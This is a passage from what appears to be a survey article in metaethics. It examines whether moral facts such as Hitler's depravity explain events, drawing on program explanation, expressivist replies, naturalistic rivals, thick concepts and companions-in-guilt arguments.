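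Their main example is a closed glass container that cracks because the water inside it is boiling. A particular group of molecules breaks the glass by striking a particular bond with enough momentum. The boiling is not efficacious, for three reasons. First, it can help to crack the glass only if the molecules do. Second, it does not produce their momentum in the way that the momentum produces the crack. Third, it does not combine with the momentum as a second force, since full knowledge of the molecules and the relevant laws would be enough to predict the crack.

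If only efficacious properties were relevant, it would be a mistake to say that the glass cracked because the water was boiling, and most explanations outside fundamental physics would be mistaken too. Jackson and Pettit conclude that the boiling is relevant without being efficacious, because it ensures that some molecules or other will strike hard enough, much as a computer program ensures a result that the machinery produces. They call an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation. From it we learn that other molecules would have cracked the glass if the actual ones had missed, which we could not learn from a description of the actual molecules.

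For Hitler, the efficacious causes are particular states of hatred, suspicion and ambition, or the brain states beneath them. His depravity meets the same three conditions as the boiling. It can lead to the orders only if those states do, it does not produce those states, and it does not combine with them to produce the orders. But a person cannot be depraved without having some vicious traits, so his depravity ensured that he had some. If he had still been depraved but lacked his particular suspicions, other vicious traits would have taken their place and led him to commit atrocities. On this account, citing his depravity explains his conduct by showing that it did not depend on the exact details of his psychology.

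The last step is the weakest. Boiling makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough to crack it, but many depraved people are lazy, cowardly or interested only in money, and would never organize a genocide. Depravity might ensure that a man with Hitler's power would do something terrible, but that is much less specific than genocide. A realist can specify a more particular kind of depravity, but the more they specify, the closer they come to listing Hitler's traits. The step also relies on a different counterfactual from the one in Sturgeon's test. Sturgeon asked what Hitler would have done if he had not been depraved, whereas a program explanation depends on what he would have done if he had been depraved in some other way.

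### Miller's objection and the replies

Miller rejected the defense he had built, for a different reason. He thinks program explanations seem indispensable to us only because our knowledge is limited. A being who knew every lower-level fact, and how things would have gone in every relevant alternative, would not need to know that the water was boiling to work out what other molecules would have done. We could still tell this being that the water was boiling, but Miller does not count leaving that out as a loss, since the question is whether we have to accept such higher-level facts in the first place. Similarly, a being who knew every detail of Hitler's mind, and what he would have done with any other set of traits, would learn nothing from hearing that he was depraved. Miller concludes that program explanations give us no reason to accept moral properties.

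Mark Nelson (2006), in *Moral realism and program explanation*, replied that knowing a fact is different from being able to explain it. Miller's being knows that the glass would still have cracked if the actual molecules had missed, and it may even know which molecules would have cracked it instead. But those molecules cannot explain the general fact that some molecules or other would have cracked the glass, because that would have been true even if others had taken their place. Nelson thinks only the boiling explains it. The parallel claim about Hitler is that listing what he would have done with each set of vicious traits does not explain why they would all have led to atrocities.

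Miller replied in *Moral Realism and Program Explanation: A Very Short Symposium* (2009) that Nelson's general fact needs no such explanation. On a standard theory, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the closest possible world where its first part holds. Which world is closest depends on what the speaker has in mind. In Field's example, a cautious man named Charlie is walking toward an icy path. "If he walks any further, he will fall" can be true when the speaker is talking about the ice, and "If he walks any further, he will not fall" can be true when the speaker is talking about Charlie's caution. A being who knows what a speaker means therefore knows which world is relevant, and can see which molecules crack the glass in that world without using the idea of temperature.

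Paul Bloomfield took Nelson's side in the same symposium. He described two worlds in which the water is boiling and different molecules crack the glass, and a third in which the water is not boiling but an angel speeds up the molecules. Context may rule out the third, but Bloomfield thinks it cannot be used to choose between the first two, because the counterfactual does not specify which molecules would have cracked the glass. To identify the right group of worlds, even Miller's being has to pick out those in which the water is boiling. Bloomfield added that stating the conditions under which a sentence is true does not explain why it is true under them.

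Field, whose thesis Miller supervised, defends Miller. He says the being already knows everything about the context, and that Nelson and Bloomfield are in effect asking why a sentence means what it means. His reply seems to miss Nelson's question, which is why so many different arrangements of molecules would have had the same result. Someone could know the outcome of each arrangement and still not know what the arrangements had in common.

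Even if Nelson is right about the water, the case of Hitler needs further argument. Perhaps the different sets of vicious traits share an indifference to other people's suffering, which a psychologist could describe without calling anyone depraved. Sturgeon wrote in 2006 that evaluative terms may be the only ones we have for describing a cause at the right level of generality. If that is true of Hitler, a program explanation has to mention his depravity or something like it. Nobody in this exchange shows that it is true, and nobody could show it by analogy with boiling water.

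Miller's argument applies to every higher-level property, including temperature. He can consistently accept temperature on other grounds, for instance that it is identical to a property of the molecules. Cornell realists cannot similarly identify depravity with some set of non-moral traits, since they hold that moral properties are irreducible. But they can fairly ask whether ethics should have to meet a standard that biology and psychology might also fail.

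### Explanation without causation

Baysan considers whether moral facts might explain things without causing them. He discusses cases from Stringer (2021) in which a past wrong changes the moral status of a later act. For example, the Post Office is obliged to compensate its branch managers because it wronged them, and the same payments would not have been obligatory otherwise. Stringer takes this as moral causation, since the wrong makes a difference to what comes later. Baysan disagrees because he thinks a moral principle about compensating those we harm is enough to account for the difference. Non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are not natural, can accept that principle while denying that moral facts cause anything. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, thinks that even non-naturalists should stay open to the possibility that moral facts cause things.

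Baysan leaves open whether moral facts cause anything, but he suggests that they at least give normative explanations. The injustice of the prosecutions explains why outrage was a fitting response, whatever caused people to feel it. Similarly, Hitler's depravity might explain why it is fitting to be horrified by him. Harman could allow much of this, since he granted in 1977 that moral principles may explain why an act is wrong. But Sturgeon claimed that Hitler's depravity helps explain why he gave the orders and why people came to think him depraved, and a normative explanation does not account for either.

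## From 1991: whether moral explanations support moral realism

In 2006 Sturgeon argued that explanations like "Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved" give us some reason to accept moral realism. He found it hard to see how decency could stop people from doing certain things, or how injustice could provoke rebellions, unless decency and injustice were real features of the world. But this inference can fail even if the explanations are good.

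### Whether expressivists can give the same explanation

Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, argued in "Just Causes" (1991) that expressivists can accept moral explanations. Expressivism seems to rule them out, because if people who call Hitler depraved are only expressing disapproval, the word "depraved" does not name anything that could have led him to give the orders. Blackburn used the example of children who thrive because they had a decent upbringing. An upbringing is decent because of its other features, such as meeting the child's needs and responding when the child tries to communicate. These features make the child thrive, and a speaker can refer to them with the word "decent" while also expressing approval. In the same way, someone who says that Hitler acted out of depravity condemns him and refers to the hatred and callousness they condemn him for. The hatred and callousness led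 to the orders, so the explanation can be good even if "depraved" names no further property.

Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, defends a version of this account and uses the sentence about Hitler as one of his examples. He first argues that expressivists who want to speak of moral knowledge need some moral explanations, because we count a belief as knowledge only if its truth helps to explain why the person holds it. Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, imagines learning that scientists made up the theory of evolution to gain the status of priests, and that the supposed traces of evolution played no part in their doing so. We would then stop believing in evolution.

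They also cannot treat every moral explanation as shorthand for one about people's moral beliefs, so that "injustice caused the revolution" means only that workers thought they were suffering injustice. Sinclair takes one objection from "Contents and Causes", Sturgeon's 1991 reply to Blackburn, which is that if the injustice explains why the workers believed they were suffering it, it also helps to explain the revolution. In addition, a decent upbringing can help a child even if nobody in the family thinks of it as decent.

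Sturgeon's main complaint, made in a 1992 paper, was that accounts like Blackburn's treat moral explanations as second-rate, important only because of the non-moral explanations they point to, whereas ordinary speakers see no such difference between the two. He later added that people are sometimes surer of a moral explanation than of the standard behind it. For example, someone may be confident that injustice destabilizes societies without a clear idea of what injustice consists in.

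Sinclair replies that many respectable explanations work the way Blackburn describes. He borrows Blackburn's example of a conductor who is annoyed because someone coughed. Brian coughed, but the conductor would have been just as annoyed if anyone else had. "Someone coughed" conveys this, so it is a program explanation, like the one that cites the boiling water. Sinclair thinks "depraved" works similarly. Each speaker has a moral standard, a way of getting from the non-moral features of a person or situation to a moral verdict, and many different sets of traits may count as depraved by that standard. A speaker who says that Hitler acted out of depravity implies that he had one of these sets, and that the others would also have led him to commit atrocities. On this view, "depraved" can convey this information without referring to a moral property. The person who does not know what injustice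 consists in may believe that some feature of a society, whatever it is, both makes it unjust and destabilizes it.

On this account, people can agree about what caused an event and still disagree about its moral explanation. In one of Sinclair's examples, Cain and Ayn agree that bankers' greed caused the financial crisis of 2008, but Cain regards greed as a vice and Ayn regards it as a virtue. Cain cannot accept Ayn's claim that the bankers' virtue caused the crisis, because he would have to agree that the bankers were virtuous. Similarly, an admirer of Hitler could accept everything a historian says about why Hitler gave the orders and still deny that he was depraved. A realist will say that the admirer has missed a fact that helps explain the orders, while an expressivist will say that he understands the causes but has the wrong attitude to them.

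Nelson's question about the boiling water also arises here. If the different sets of vicious traits have nothing in common except that a speaker condemns them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all led to atrocities. Blackburn offers the start of an answer when he says that we call certain upbringings decent largely because they make children thrive. Perhaps we likewise call certain traits depraved largely because they lead people to do terrible things. That removes the coincidence but makes the explanation less informative, because "he was depraved" then comes close to "he had traits of the kind that lead to atrocities."

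Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, argues that realists cannot start from the premise that moral properties explain things, because that assumes what they want to prove. Both sides agree only that people give moral explanations and find them informative. To infer from this that there are moral properties, realists also need the premise that the moral words in these explanations refer to such properties, and expressivists offer a different account of how those words function.

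Majors had argued that we should take talk of moral causes at face value unless we have a special reason not to. Sinclair answers that we take a word like "round" to refer to a property because nobody has a plausible alternative account of it, but there is such an account of moral words. Realists might still show that expressivism fails for other reasons. For instance, expressivists have notorious difficulty with sentences such as "If Hitler was depraved, his admirers were wrong about him", in which the speaker does not condemn anyone. But even if that difficulty defeats expressivism, the objection does not depend on moral explanations.

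Expressivists do reject one kind of moral explanation. When they explain why people make moral judgments at all, they cite the usefulness of coordinating attitudes, not moral facts that the judgments respond to. Sturgeon objected in 1995 that we normally abandon a judgment when we learn that it does not respond to the facts. Sinclair replies that this happens when we discover that it came from something we disapprove of, such as prejudice. Someone who condemns Hitler for his cruelty will not usually withdraw the judgment on hearing that moral language evolved to help people cooperate.

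### Whether naturalistic explanations are better

An expressivist can accept that Hitler's depravity explains his orders. Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, denies that realists are entitled even to this claim. He thinks Harman and Sturgeon misdirected the debate by arguing over whether moral facts are relevant to explanations. The usual argument for realism is that we should accept the properties that figure in the best explanation of our experience, so realists have to show that moral explanations are better than their rivals.

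Leiter compares explanations by two standards that he takes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, consilience and simplicity. A theory is more consilient the more kinds of fact it explains, and simpler the fewer extra assumptions it needs to explain them. He then considers two naturalistic accounts of why people make moral judgments. In Freud's account, a child gives up an intense attachment to its parents and compensates by identifying with them. The child's aggression turns inward and becomes the conscience. The other account is evolutionary. W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping others can spread if the helper's relatives benefit enough, since they are likely to carry the same gene. This may help to explain why people value altruism, which Leiter takes to be central to morality. Both theories also explain things outside morality, and neither includes moral facts. Adding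 moral facts makes the overall account more complicated, so anyone who adds them needs to show what we gain by it.

These rivals explain particular moral judgments less well than Leiter suggests. He admits that Freud's theory is controversial and assumes that the relevant part of it is true. The evolutionary theory may explain why people have consciences, but it does not explain why they think that Hitler, but not Franklin Roosevelt, was depraved. To explain that, we have to mention what Hitler did and then ask why he did it, which was Sturgeon's original question.

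Leiter says he would take it as "a bit of a joke" if someone told him that Hitler acted as he did because he was morally depraved, since this only repeats what needs explaining. He prefers the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's study of Hitler in *Childhood and Society*, which does not appeal to moral facts. The charge of repetition is overstated. People can take part in atrocities out of fear, obedience or false beliefs, and someone who cites depravity is denying that Hitler acted for those reasons. But the explanation adds little beyond that, and much less than Erikson's does.

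Leiter also cites Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's principle that an explanation of an event is fully adequate only if we could have used it to predict the event. Nobody could have predicted the Holocaust just from knowing that Hitler was depraved. Probably nobody could have predicted it from Erikson's account either, so this principle does not clearly favor the naturalistic rival.

Leiter thinks that historians give moral explanations little support. He mentions Thomas Haskell's account of the end of slavery as a possible exception, but he finds it unclear whether Haskell's account depends on slavery's being wrong or only on people's coming to believe that it was. For the end of racial segregation in the United States, he lists three causes that historians usually emphasize:

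- Black southerners moved north, where they gained real political power in some congressional districts in the 1930s and 1940s.
- Black veterans of the Second World War, frustrated when segregation kept them from using their benefits, joined with Black trade unionists to lead local civil rights campaigns.
- During the Cold War, segregation damaged American efforts to win support in Africa and Asia.

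None of these causes is the injustice of segregation. A realist can reply that the injustice led to at least two of them, because the veterans were responding to unjust treatment and foreign observers were repelled by it. Leiter would presumably say that their beliefs about injustice are enough to explain their reactions. In "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997), the political philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of slavery, and not only people's belief that it was unjust, contributed to its end, partly because slavery conflicted with the interests of enslaved people. Leiter responds that we can define interests without moral terms, for example as what people would want under suitable conditions. He also points out that Cohen says only that injustice explains people's moral convictions "in part", which is a weaker claim than that it belongs to the best explanation.

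Leiter grants Sturgeon that a moral and a non-moral explanation may both be true, but asks which is best. That reply has force against anyone who infers that moral facts exist because they figure in the best explanation. It has less force against Sturgeon, who had given up that standard by 2006.

David Brink offers realists a more direct answer. He argues that racial oppression explains the protests in apartheid South Africa better than the particular laws in force do, because slightly different laws would have provoked protests too. If he is right, the moral explanation is better than this rival because it supplies information the rival leaves out. But a critic may doubt that "racial oppression" is a moral term.

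### Whether "depraved" is a moral term

Cline develops this doubt into an objection. Unlike Leiter, he is willing to grant that racial oppression caused protests in South Africa and that honesty makes people trust one another. "Honest" and "oppressive" express thick concepts, which seem to both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate with little description. Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), which argues that most thick words are not evaluative in meaning, and that people hear an evaluation in them because speakers who use them usually share certain values.

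One of Väyrynen's arguments uses the word "lewd". Suppose someone calls Madonna's stage show lewd, and a friend who shares their attitude to lewdness replies that it is not. The friend is denying that the show is sexually explicit enough to count as lewd, not that lewd shows are bad. So the idea that lewdness is bad is still conveyed when the sentence is negated, whereas what a sentence entails normally is not. A third person could also say, without misunderstanding the word, that the show is not bad in any way, whether or not it is lewd. Both observations suggest that the evaluation is not part of what "lewd" means.

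If this holds for thick words in general, "honesty engenders trust" is a true explanation in descriptive terms. Someone can accept it without accepting any irreducible moral property, even if honesty is good. Cline compares this to a neurosurgeon telling a colleague that a patient has damage to the fusiform gyrus, a region of the brain. The colleague will understand that the patient may have trouble recognizing faces, but the explanation still cites a brain region, not a psychological ability.

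Cornell realists could regain these explanations by identifying goodness with descriptive properties such as honesty, but they would then be reductive naturalists like Harman. Otherwise they have to rely on explanations that use thin moral terms, and Cline thinks these explanations are poor. Saying that Mother Teresa won a Nobel Prize because of her goodness is less informative than saying she won it because of her selfless charity, since many very good people win nothing.

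Cline puts the Hitler example among the thin explanations. He says in a footnote that he does not know what moral depravity is, apart from being very bad morally, and then sets the example aside. Väyrynen's test supports him to some extent. "Her show is lewd, but there is nothing bad about that" makes sense, while "Hitler was morally depraved, but there was nothing bad about that" sounds like a contradiction. The evaluation seems to be part of the meaning of "depraved", especially after "morally". Cline's argument about thick words therefore does not disqualify Sturgeon's example as a moral explanation.

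The example escapes that argument but faces the charge that it explains very little. If "depraved" means no more than "very bad", it does not distinguish Hitler from a swindler or a poisoner. In ordinary use the word seems to mean somewhat more, since it suggests a corrupted character that no longer recoils from evil. A realist could argue that "depraved" is evaluative in meaning and still descriptive enough to explain something. Väyrynen himself leaves room for exceptions, because he is unsure how to treat pejorative words. But the critic can then ask whether the descriptive part, the lack of any recoil, is the whole explanation.

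Realists can also reject Väyrynen's view, which Cline assumes for the sake of argument but acknowledges is controversial, or argue that a very general explanation is sometimes the right one. Perhaps being good in any of many ways tends to make a person's life go well. An explanation that cites only honesty or kindness would not capture this. Cline answers that a reductive naturalist can say this too. He leaves Boyd out of his criticism because Boyd's case for realism does not center on everyday explanations of this kind.

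### Whether moral facts have to explain anything

These objections matter to realists only if moral facts must explain something before we can justifiably accept them. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who defended moral explanations himself, questioned that requirement in "Moral Theory and Explanatory Impotence" (1988). The blog post *A new argument for moral realism?* (2009) quotes a later and clearer statement of his argument. Anyone who thinks that some evidence justifies a conclusion is making a claim about value, though epistemic rather than moral value. Harman makes such claims when he says that we should accept what best explains our observations. If he can legitimately make them without first showing that epistemic value causes anything, we need a reason to treat moral value differently.

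Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, builds a longer argument on this comparison. He concedes that moral facts never cause anything, and so would side with Harman about Hitler. But he thinks the same is true of facts about which beliefs are justified. We may say that researchers used a double-blind study because it was the best way to test a drug, just as Sturgeon says that Woodworth failed because he was no damned good. But the researchers acted on their belief that the method was best. Koons concludes that if we reject moral facts because they have no effects, we must also reject the difference between justified and unjustified beliefs, which science cannot do without.

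Harman can avoid this problem, since he accepts facts that reduce to facts with explanatory power. Perhaps a justified belief is simply one that a reliable process has produced. Koons replies that nothing in principle makes such a reduction harder for morality than for justification. Even if he is right, this would help reductive naturalists more than Cornell realists.

Koons's own defense of morality is practical. The rules of basketball explain no observations, but nobody thinks we should therefore stop playing, since people play for fun and exercise. Similarly, moral talk helps people live together, and talk of justification helps science progress. The defense does not extend to astrology, which is meant to predict the future and fails to do so. Nor does it amount to moral realism. Koons is prepared to concede that there are no moral entities and that moral claims are true only in the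 way that claims about the average American are, although no such person exists.

The comparison with justification has become a common reply to error theorists. In *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, Wittwer calls it a "companions in guilt" strategy and cites versions by Terence Cuneo, Ramon Das and Richard Rowland. Its strength depends on whether justification explains as little as Koons says. A skeptic about morality might hold that we need facts about good evidence to explain why scientific methods succeed, but do not need moral facts for anything comparable.

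Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, argues that Harman's requirement undermines itself. As Pust formulates it, the requirement is that, apart from claims about which judgments a person makes, the person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of those judgments. This principle is itself a claim about justification, and its truth does not seem to explain why anyone makes any judgment. So if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Its defenders cannot reply that it is intuitively obvious, because they have rejected intuitions as evidence for claims of this sort. Pust acknowledges that the principle might still be true, but argues that nobody can consistently use it to show that moral beliefs are unjustified.

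The objection works against the principle as Pust states it, but Harman's considered view in 1977 was weaker, because he allowed for beliefs about reducible facts. Someone who revised the principle to match could try to show that facts about justification are reducible. If that worked, the principle might pass its own test.

Pust's argument also raises a problem for Sturgeon. The claim that Hitler would have had different traits if he had not been depraved relies on supervenience. If supervenience is true, it is necessarily true, and it is hard to see how a necessary truth could help to cause anyone's judgments. Sturgeon therefore cannot both accept Harman's requirement in this strict form and rely on supervenience. He could reply that we should accept supervenience as part of a larger theory that explains observations, as Harman says of mathematics, but he would first have to show that the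 moral part of that theory explains something.

Ronald Dworkin rejected the requirement altogether in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996). He held that moral claims are not claims about causes, and that we can assess them only by moral argument. On his view, if the best moral argument supports the judgment that Hitler was depraved, he was depraved, whether or not his depravity affected anything. Leiter notes the similarity to Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1980 that a claim about what reasons people have is not a claim about the best explanation of anything.

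Sturgeon thought that this kind of answer made moral knowledge harder to understand. In many other areas, we know about things because they affect us. If Hitler's depravity has no effect on what anyone believes, a realist has to explain why our beliefs about depravity are ever correct, except by luck. Dworkin would answer that people can have good moral reasons for their convictions whatever caused them. A skeptic will then ask why those causes would lead people to recognize good reasons and not bad ones. Tilley (2020) continues the dispute in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, criticizing Elizabeth Tropman's attempt to show that demanding such explanations from realists is inappropriate.

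If Dworkin is right, realists could give up the claim that depravity explains Hitler's orders and still hold that he was depraved. Majors takes a position between Dworkin's and Harman's. Sinclair reports that Majors thinks explanatory success is sufficient to vindicate moral properties but not necessary. On this view, Sturgeon's explanation could support realism, though realism would not depend on it. It could do so only if "depraved" refers to a property, which expressivists deny.
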